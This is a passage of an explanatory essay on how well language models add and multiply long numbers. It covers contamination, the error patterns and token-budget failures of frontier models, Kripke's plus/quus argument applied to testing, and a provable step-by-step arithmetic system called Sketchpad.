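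Shi and colleagues show that exact repetition doesn't explain the difference, because some ordinary web text occurred more often in the training data and was harder to detect. Near-copies might explain it. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the developers also trained the model on thousands of GSM8K questions with the numbers changed, and on a rewritten version of every training question. The tests may have detected the combined effect of all these variants. Even so, the tests' success with carefully written word problems gives little reason to expect them to work on plain sums, which have almost no wording to recognise.

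### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers can instead study a model whose training data are public and ask whether its behaviour carries over to closed models. They can then check details that a closed model's developer leaves out. For example, Dalton's search for six-digit sums did not cover Olmo 3's pretraining data. *Olmo 3* lists 10.7 billion tokens of "Dolmino Math" in the 100-billion-token stage at the end of pretraining. The OLMo 2 collection that contains the generated calculations has the same name and size, so Olmo 3 was probably trained on them too. Researchers can download the files and count how many of the numbers have six digits.

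Open models are also evidence of what developers do. OLMo 2's developers added calculations to its training data to fix a common weakness. Other companies' models have the same weakness, and those companies could add calculations just as easily, so it would be surprising if none had. But this doesn't establish how many sums Alibaba added to Qwen2.5's data, or how long they were.

Open models are not independent of closed ones either. About 6.5 billion tokens of OLMo 2's mathematics data are problems that a Qwen2.5 model rewrote as conversations. The rewritten text is public, so researchers can still count every sum in it. But if OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 make similar mistakes, OLMo 2 may have learned them from Qwen2.5.

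The most relevant difference between the two families is that training with meaningless rewards improved Qwen's ability to complete benchmark questions but not OLMo's, so results about memory in one may not hold for the other. Even if experiments on an open model show that a certain amount of practice is enough to produce a certain score, a closed model with the same score may not have had that practice.

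## Frontier models on sums of up to 1,000 digits

Outsiders can't tell how many long sums OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used in training, but they can measure how long a sum can be before a model's accuracy drops, and study its errors. Two tests from 2026 did this with some of the strongest models of the time. One asked for only the answer to sums of up to 100 digits. The other went up to 1,000 digits and let models write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. Their scores aren't comparable because the tests used different models and prompts and allowed different amounts of working.

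### Up to 100 digits with just the answer

Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, published the first test in February 2026. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. Their grading was lenient. A program removed commas, picked out the string of digits closest to the right sum, and accepted the reply if that string was exactly right, so a reply that gave both a right and a wrong answer would pass.

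Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without code execution as the numbers got longer, and most of these models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. GPT-5's accuracy at individual lengths stayed between about 70% and 100%. Accuracy also changed unevenly with length, and some models did better at certain lengths than at shorter ones.

The models were told to give only the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they reply. Bie and colleagues don't report how much hidden reasoning they allowed, so the scores may mix sums a model answered at once with sums it worked out in steps.

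### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum is 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

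A close-carry error is a missed carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10, or an unneeded carry from a column that adds up to 9. In 362 + 245, the tens column adds up to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 5 instead of 6. In 362 + 235, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts with 6 instead of 5. The researchers looked only at the first wrong digit of each answer. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was one too small and the column to its right added up to 10, or if it was one too large and that column added up to 9.

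Misalignments and close carries together made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, but only 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

Both kinds of error suggest that the model was adding in columns. A misaligned answer begins with the correct sum of the wrong columns, so the model added and carried properly but lined up the wrong digits. A close-carry error leaves most of the answer intact. We would not expect either pattern from a model that was guessing.

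Tokenisation affects how often misalignment happens. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. It uses three-digit tokens, so a 21-digit number becomes seven full tokens that match the thousands groups. A 22-digit number leaves a single digit at the end, and each full token straddles two thousands groups. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also use three-digit tokens, rose and fell in the same three-digit cycle. These two models most often shifted a number by three places, the width of one token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read one digit per token, usually shifted it by one place and showed no such cycle.

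The three-digit cycle shows that some of the errors come from how the numbers are split into tokens. If long sums were hard only because they are rare in training, 21-digit sums would be at least as hard as 20-digit ones. Larger tokens are not purely a disadvantage, though, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

### How a known rule can produce a falling curve

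Bie and colleagues apply the formula for independent errors to close carries alone. If a language model handles every other column correctly and gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, a sum with $n$ close carries is right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

In random sums, about 19% of columns are close carries. Two random digits add up to 8, 9 or 10 with probabilities of 9%, 10% and 9%. Without an incoming carry, the column total is 9 or 10 when the digits add up to 9 or 10. With one, it is 9 or 10 when they add up to 8 or 9. Either way the chance is 19%. A 100-digit sum therefore has about 19 close carries, and the formula gives these accuracies:

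| Chance of error per close carry | 20 digits | 100 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 14% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 83% |

The imagined model in the middle row has learned the rule for addition at every length, and it is as accurate on each column of a 1,000-digit sum as on each column of a short one. It still gets most 1,000-digit sums wrong. We should therefore expect accuracy to fall as sums get longer even when a model has learned the rule but applies it imperfectly, so the decline doesn't show that the model has reached the edge of its training data.

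To test independence, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and set $p$ to match each model's overall error rate on them. They then checked where the first carry error occurred in each answer. The positions were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. GPT-5 made too few close-carry errors on these sums to provide much evidence for or against independence.

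This supports the idea that errors don't build up within a sum, but it doesn't show whether $p$ stays the same as sums get longer. If longer sums were unfamiliar in a way that made an error more likely in every column, $p$ would be higher at 100 digits than at 20, but errors at each length could still be independent. Ruling this out would require estimating $p$ separately at several lengths.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a mechanism for such errors. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each column they calculated a "carry potential" from the digit totals $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ of the columns to its right:

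$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The model's internal state varied smoothly with $\Phi$, and its errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of $\Phi$ and then rounds it, so a small error can push the estimate past a whole number and change the carry.

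When a model adds two numbers, a column total of 9 puts $\Phi$ between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. These are the close carries that the much larger models have trouble with. Wen and colleagues could also often read the right digit from Qwen's internal state when it was about to write a wrong one, and used this to correct some of its answers.

The small-independent-errors explanation has limits. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long step-by-step puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. This is consistent with errors at close carries, but it means that a single average error rate per step can mislead. The mechanism also seems specific to addition. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the noisy-rounding model to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, it predicted the errors worse than a flat line did.

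Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not.

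This effect matters less for exact scores on a single sum than it seems to, because one wrong digit already makes the answer wrong. The errors that follow from it only change how many digits are wrong, which could explain why some wrong answers are far off.

### Up to 1,000 digits with written steps

The second test gave models much more room to work out their answers. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, ran it to compare them with a new system for exact arithmetic. It has 100 sums, 20 each at 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, and 120 products, 20 each at 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 20 digits. Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance and gave each model each problem once. The prompt asked for the exact integer and did not forbid intermediate steps. All models except the Qwen models ran at high or maximum reasoning effort. With reasoning on, every model had up to 32,768 output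 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and a reply that ran out of tokens counted as wrong.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | Products (of 120) | Total (of 220) | Wrong because tokens ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 | 0 of 4 |
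| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 | 9 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 | 17 of 21 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 | 48 of 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 | 18 of 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 152 | 63 of 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 | 68 of 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 | 93 of 99 |

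GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, as well as every sum of up to 100 digits. They made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each length had only 20 problems, so small differences between models mean little. Even a perfect score is weak evidence that a model never makes mistakes, since a model that is right 86% of the time would get all 20 problems right about 5% of the time.

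The errors of the top two models are consistent with rare slips at a constant rate. GPT-6.1 Sol added 28,800 columns in all and got three sums wrong. If one slip spoiled each of those sums, it slipped about once in 9,600 columns. At that rate we would expect it to get about 19 of the 300-digit sums and 18 of the 1,000-digit sums right, and it got 18 and 19. Claude's four wrong sums imply one slip in 7,200 columns, which predicts scores of about 19 and 17, and it got 19 and 17. Seven errors are too few to confirm a constant rate, but nothing in these results suggests a length at which the method stops working.

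The wrong answers from these two models differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit looks like a missed carry or a copying slip. An answer with 637 wrong digits probably comes from a dropped or repeated digit, which shifts all the digits on one side of it. If so, these models still make both kinds of error that Bie and colleagues described, but much less often.

### Running out of tokens

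DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18 of the 300-digit sums right but only two of the 1,000-digit ones. In 17 of its 18 failures at 1,000 digits, it ran out of tokens before finishing its reply. Of the three replies it finished, two were right. Without this information, the scores could suggest that the model had passed the limit of its training range, since fine-tuned models fail just as suddenly beyond theirs.

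The token budget allows about 33 tokens per column of a 1,000-digit sum, and a written step such as "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1" takes a dozen or more. A model can work through the sum once and write down the answer, but it has few tokens left for a careful check or a second attempt. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit multiplications, and the budget allows about 82 tokens for each. This difference may be why Gemini and DeepSeek did well on the longest products and badly on the longest sums.

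Some models use far more tokens than the calculation needs. When Liu and colleagues gave eight open models 32 attempts at each problem, the models wrote an average of 2,702 tokens for a base-ten addition, although no number had more than ten digits. That is roughly 490 tokens per digit. If token use grew in proportion to length, a model limited to 32,768 tokens would run out before 70 digits. Some of the tokens probably go to fixed overhead, such as restating the question, so models should be able to handle somewhat longer numbers. In Mohsenvand's test, several open models started to run out of tokens at 100 digits.

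*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the two causes of failure. If a share $\rho$ of replies hits the limit, the overall accuracy is

$$(1-\rho)\,\alpha_c + \rho\,\alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of the finished replies and $\alpha_t$ that of the cut-off ones. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, a limit of 512 tokens gave 99.0% for finished replies and 31.8% for cut-off ones. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both the accuracy of finished answers and the accuracy over all prompts. On one of its logic tests, which presents each problem in two ways, at least 99.6% of the finished answers were right, but only 87.0% and 79.1% of all prompts got a right answer.

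However, accuracy on finished replies can overstate a model's ability. Models tend to finish the problems that are easier for them, so we can't assume that they would have done equally well on the rest with more tokens. Gemini 4 Argon finished 12 of its 1,000-digit sums and got nine of them right. Running out of tokens also doesn't explain every failure. Gemma 4 31B completed 46 of its 64 wrong replies, including all 11 of its wrong 15-digit products.

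### Newer results without written steps

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested five existing models from several companies with their reasoning switched off. This is a cleaner answer-only test than the one by Bie and colleagues. The models had to add binary numbers after seeing three solved examples, and none reached 90% accuracy at the largest size, 128. When allowed a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 hit the token limit on between 3% and 25% of the additions.

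Altabaa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on binary addition. As the sums grew, these models failed to meet the same 90% standard, even when the training data included sums of the size tested. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' model never learned four-digit products, which were also within its training range. It's unclear from theory whether better training could fix the failures on addition, because four of the seven theories of transformers that Altabaa and colleagues compared predict that addition should be easy in a single pass, while three predict that it should be hard.

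The running-total task shows how much written steps help when the sums stay the same. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add a list of two-digit numbers in one reply, and measured the longest list each could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, managed at most six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100. Among other models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Reasoning training may have improved R1 in other ways too, but such a large gap is hard to explain without the written steps.

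Models have also improved at multiplication, although some reports of progress need care. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, marked every model wrong on 987,654,321 times 123,456,789 in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got it right on all five tries, along with six smaller multiplications. But the program that graded the May 2025 test had rounded the expected answer, so it would have rejected a correct reply. The digits of the two numbers also follow an obvious pattern, and their product may well be on the web.

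### What makes a sum hard now

MATH 401 counted twelve-digit sums and five-digit products as hard, and GPT-4 got none of those products right in 2023. In Mohsenvand's test, four models got all 20 of the 20-digit products right. The number of digits still matters, mainly because it determines how many steps a model has to complete without a mistake and within its budget.

Even a good measure of that work predicts success only under specific conditions. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) defines a problem's "arithmetic load" as its total number of digits times its number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. The tested models' accuracy was often close to zero at loads above 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. Four models now solve products of two 20-digit numbers, which have a load of about 1,450.

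Balter and colleagues also gave models the same multiplication problems as text, pictures and speech. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they often got the product wrong. So the difficulty was mostly in the calculation, whether or not the form of the question was familiar.

Writing out the steps makes most of a long calculation familiar to a model. If it adds column by column, each of the 1,000 columns is one of the same 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. The carry is already written down, so the model doesn't have to look far ahead even when a carry passes through many columns. This may be why Dalton found that Olmo 3, which wrote out its steps, did best on the sums with long chains of carries, getting at least 96.8% right. It got only 66% to 74% right on sums with what he calls carry distractors, so written steps don't protect a model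 from every misleading pattern.

A chain of thought may not help small models at all. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems without a chain of thought, but only three with one. It ran out of tokens in all 217 of its failures with a chain of thought.

A very long sum uses familiar single-digit steps, but the model also has to find the next pair of digits among thousands, keep its place and stop at the right column. Learning the steps doesn't guarantee that a model can do this. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3 failed on larger products even after being trained on every single-digit step they require. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 usually keep track correctly over 1,000 columns. They may have learned to follow a procedure for as long as it takes, or their developers may have trained them on calculations of about this length.

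Longer sums could help separate these explanations. If GPT-6.1 Sol kept making one error per 9,600 columns, it would get about 73% of 3,000-digit sums right. A much lower score would suggest that its bookkeeping works only up to some length. The token budget would also have to grow, since 32,768 tokens would allow only about 11 per column in a 3,000-digit sum.

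## What a finite set of sums can prove

Sums can be any length, so every test of addition leaves out longer ones. If GPT-6.1 Sol got every 3,000-digit sum right, that wouldn't prove it could do 10,000-digit sums, and any further test would leave the same doubt about sums longer still. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people, who also learn to add from a limited number of examples.

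### Plus and quus

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke defines a function called quaddition, or "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant quus, so the answer should be 5. The argument goes as follows:

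1. Anyone has done only finitely many additions, so there are always larger numbers that they have never added. (The choice of 57 is only for illustration.)
2. Plus and quus agree on all the additions the person has done.
3. So those answers don't settle which of the two rules the person was following.
4. If the person was following plus, some other fact about them must make it so.
5. No such fact exists.

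The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic also grants the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. Kripke spends most of his effort on step 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten candidate facts that he rejects, including mental images, the workings of calculators and the simplicity of plus. For example, the person might say that they learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic replies that by "count" they meant "quount", which matches counting only for the heaps they have met so far. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable", and looks for a way to avoid it.

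Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, and they are enough to create a problem for tests of language models. Quus-like rules even occur in practice. For example, the fine-tuned Pythia model ignored the eleventh digit of 83186863480. The rule "add only the first ten digits" agrees with addition on every sum in its training data, which stopped at ten digits.

A single 11-digit sum exposed that rule. Kripke's own quus would also be easy to detect, since about two thirds of random sums of numbers from 0 to 99 include a number of at least 57. A test can rule out any particular quus that gives wrong answers often enough within the test's range, but not one that gives them only beyond that range.

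### Right answers by another route

Barman and colleagues apply the argument to tests of extrapolation. A model's training sums correspond to the person's past additions. Testing the model on longer sums only adds examples to a finite list, so correct answers to them don't establish that the model has the general rule either.

They go too far in saying that the plus/quus problem predicts the sudden failures of fine-tuned models just beyond their training range. Kripke's argument shows that the examples are compatible with both rules, so it predicts neither failure nor success. A model's performance on longer sums depends on its design and training.

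A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that a right answer may not show how a model got it. The prompt gave a rule for adding column by column, and models had to write down the state of the calculation after every column before giving the sum. Each model added 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. But only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct written steps. For 55900 + 40560, its steps led to 100000, but it correctly answered 96460. Over all lengths up to 50 digits, it got 594 sums right, and only 28 of those answers matched the result of its own steps.

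So the model usually reached its correct answers by a method other than the rule in the prompt. This is a different problem from quus, which gives different answers from plus on some sums, because two procedures can give the same answer to every sum, as column addition and counting marbles do. If we only want to know whether a model will be right, the procedure matters because it affects the model's answers to sums that nobody has tried.

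Barman and colleagues recommend testing whether models can form a general rule and then apply it. In one such test, Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 word problems. Of those 191 problems, it answered 181 correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. These tests usefully separate stating a rule from applying it, but they contain finitely many problems, so Barman and colleagues' own argument applies to them too.

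### Could something else settle the rule?

The paper considers several replies to the sceptic, including one that appeals to dispositions, meaning what something would do in given circumstances. A glass, for example, is disposed to break if struck. A trained model has fixed parameters, so there is a fact about how it would respond to any sum it can read, even one it is never given. Barman and colleagues answer that we would still need to know whether this is a disposition to add or to quadd.

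Kripke also objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for a person to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can define a quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Paul Boghossian's objection that the glass could be there without changing, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers. Language models have a similar limit, because each can process only a limited number of tokens at once. This hardly matters in practice, since nobody will rely on a model's answer to a sum that is too long for it to process.

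Mistakes are a more practical difficulty. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their dispositions determine which rule they follow, they are correctly following a rule that omits carrying. Kripke made the same point about machines. According to *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), we can call an output a malfunction only if we already know which function the machine computes. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the standard account of physical computation avoids this circularity.

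The person testing a language model chooses the function, so an answer that doesn't match it is wrong. We may still want to know whether the model slipped or was following a different rule, and repeating the sum would help us tell. If GPT-6.1 Sol got its three failed sums right on most further attempts, the errors were probably slips. Getting the same wrong answer every time would suggest a systematic error.

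Another reply is that a learner's built-in biases favour plus. The philosopher David Lewis argued that plus is the more natural rule to intend, because adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different. A network's design or training can give it similar biases. Barman and colleagues respond that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but this doesn't show that they can learn new rules. In their experiments, each added bias extended the range of correct addition without removing the sharp drop.

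Even so, this reply works better for language models than the other replies do, because examples and a bias together can determine how a learner goes on, even when the examples alone can't. We then need experiments to find out which biases a network has. These biases can also favour the wrong rule, as they did in the Pythia model.

Learning in the limit is a theory of learners who see more and more examples and may change their minds. For example, a tester can accept the claim that a model adds correctly at every length until the model first fails systematically, and then reject it. The tester changes their mind at most once and ends up with the right verdict, but if the claim is true, they never know when they have tested enough. Barman and colleagues object that this approach assumes that words keep the same meaning as the examples grow, which is what the sceptic disputes. The objection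 has little force here, because ordinary software computes the right answers in the same way at every length.

Kripke's solution appeals to shared practice. A community counts someone as meaning addition by "plus" if their answers agree with everyone else's often enough, and it corrects them when they go wrong. Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test is checked only against a fixed set of past judgements, with no continuing correction. Shared practice also explains only which answers count as correct, not what ability produces them.

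### What a perfect score establishes

Statistics offers a more modest answer. A test can't prove that a model has the rule, but it can limit how often the model goes wrong on sums like those in the test. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its chance of getting $n$ independent random sums all right is $p^n$. The lowest accuracy that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

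$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Sums, all answered correctly | Lowest plausible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

When a model gets all 20 sums of one length right, its true accuracy at that length could still be as low as 86%. (A two-sided interval, which also allows for errors in the other direction, starts at 83%.) *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula for error bars breaks down here. For a perfect score, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the model never fails. The paper describes the exact Clopper–Pearson interval as one alternative.

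In terms of Kripke's example, 20 correct answers make it implausible that the model follows a rule that differs from addition on more than 14% of sums of that length, but they can't exclude a rule that differs on one sum in a million.

The limit also applies only to sums drawn in the same way. A column whose digits add up to 9 passes along any carry it receives. Twenty random 1,000-digit sums have 20,000 columns in total, but they will rarely include more than five such columns in a row. A model could therefore get all 20 sums right and still fail whenever a carry has to pass through 50 columns.

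A score at one length does not limit the error rate at another. Predicting a score at 3,000 digits from scores at 1,000 is itself extrapolation, and it requires an extra assumption, such as a constant error rate per column.

### Checking every step instead of every sum

There are infinitely many sums, but column addition uses only a few different steps. If a model could see only one step at a time, a tester could check every possible step. Mohsenvand built Sketchpad to make this possible.

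Its model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can read images as well as text, with a small set of added parameters trained for arithmetic. An ordinary program, the runtime, writes the problem on a grid called the sheet. For addition, the runtime shows the model an image of three cells, which hold the incoming carry and the two digits of one column. The model gives the total for that column. The runtime writes down the digit and the carry, then moves one column to the left. The carry is the only information the model receives from earlier steps.

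For 967 + 58, the steps are:

| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output | Runtime writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 7 | 8 | 15 | 5, carry 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | 9 | blank | 10 | 0, carry 1 |
| 1 | blank | blank | 1 | 1 |
| blank | blank | blank | halt | nothing |

Each view in an addition problem consists of three cells. The carry cell is blank or 1, and each of the other two is blank or one of ten digits, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Multiplication adds 1,553, and subtraction and the steps needed for division and square roots add 651, for a total of 2,446.

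Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the model gives the right output for every view that can come up, it gets every problem right, whatever its length. The model's first output is correct, so the sheet looks as it would in a correct calculation, and the next view is also one the tester has checked. The same argument applies to every later step. The converse also holds, as long as different outputs leave different marks on the sheet. If the model answered 11 instead of 12 for the second row above, it would get 967 + 58 wrong, along with every other sum containing that step.

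This rules out any quus that differs from plus only for large numbers. The three cells look the same in a three-digit sum and a million-digit one, so the model cannot detect that the numbers are large.

Sketchpad passed all 2,446 checks and solved all 220 problems in the comparison with frontier models. Without the theorem, those 220 correct answers would show only that its accuracy on such problems is probably at least 98.6%.

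### Why the same check fails for a chain of thought

In a chain of thought, the model can read all its earlier steps as it writes the next one. Theorem 2 states that, under this condition, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. For any such set, some model passes every test but gets a longer calculation wrong.

Mohsenvand proves this by constructing one. The task is trivial, since the model only has to repeat its current state at every step. One part of the model looks up the right state and gives it a lead of $R$ over the wrong one. Another part, an attention head, adds this much to the score of the wrong state:

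$$\frac{4Rk}{e^c + n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens after the first one, $k$ is the number of those that mark a new step, and $c$ is a setting of the attention head. Early in the calculation, $e^c$ is much larger than $n$, so the added score is tiny. About half of the tokens mark new steps, so the added score rises towards $2R$ as the calculation gets longer. Once it passes $R$, the model chooses the wrong state. A larger $c$ delays this failure, so for any maximum test length, some value of $c$ makes the model fail only on longer calculations. If the same model has access to only its current step, $k$ and $n$ never grow and the model is always right.

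The theorem shows that tests alone can't rule out something like this in GPT-6.1 Sol, not that the model contains it. Other knowledge about a model could rule it out. The paper also proves that a guarantee is possible if the earlier steps can never change the model's scores by more than a fixed, small enough amount, but researchers would have to analyse the network itself to establish that limit. For sums up to a fixed length, testing every case would be enough in principle, but there are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers.

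### What the guarantee leaves out

Both theorems have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But Theorem 1 covers only the model's part of the work. It assumes that the runtime shows the model only views from the list, and that the written procedure computes sums. For Sketchpad's actual layouts, these assumptions depend on conventional reasoning and testing, not Lean proofs. The runtime checks at every step that the view is on the list, and Mohsenvand also tested this on 1,000 random problems for each procedure. The assumptions are reasonable because the procedures are the familiar pencil-and-paper ones.

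Small rounding differences between computers also change a model's scores, and a large enough change could alter an answer. On the laptop that ran the check, the right output led every alternative by at least 3.02 points, so the result holds if every score changes by less than 1.51. Compressing a model can change its scores by more than that. In an earlier version of Sketchpad, storing each parameter in four bits turned one lead of 9.4 points into a deficit of 8.9. Guaranteeing the result on a new graphics processor requires a full check, which took 3.5 minutes on the laptop, but by default the software repeats only the tenth of the checks with the smallest leads.

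The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of calculation. A version of the model trained for conversation writes a short program for the sheet when a reply needs exact arithmetic. It translated about 7% of new word problems incorrectly, and exact addition can't correct those errors. On new questions from GSM8K, this version scored 5.8 percentage points below the original model.

### Extrapolation or a way around it

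Sketchpad's developer trained the model on all 2,446 views and then tested it on the same ones. Before this training, the model gave the right outputs for only 12 of them. Testing on the training data would be contamination on an ordinary benchmark, but this list is complete, so there are no unseen views to test.

The whole system extrapolates, in that it adds numbers far longer than any its developer could have tried. The network within it doesn't need to extrapolate, because Sketchpad gives it only items it saw in training. A table with 2,446 rows could replace the network.

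The system can go on to longer sums because of the loop in the runtime, which a person wrote. The network signals when an addition is finished and chooses the next operation in a multiplication, but the runtime finds the next column and keeps track of the position. In Dziri and colleagues' study, GPT-3 had to do that tracking itself, and it failed on larger products. GPT-6.1 Sol also has to track its own position when it writes out a 1,000-digit sum, so its 19 correct answers out of 20 are better evidence of extrapolation by a network than Sketchpad's perfect score, even though they come with no guarantee.
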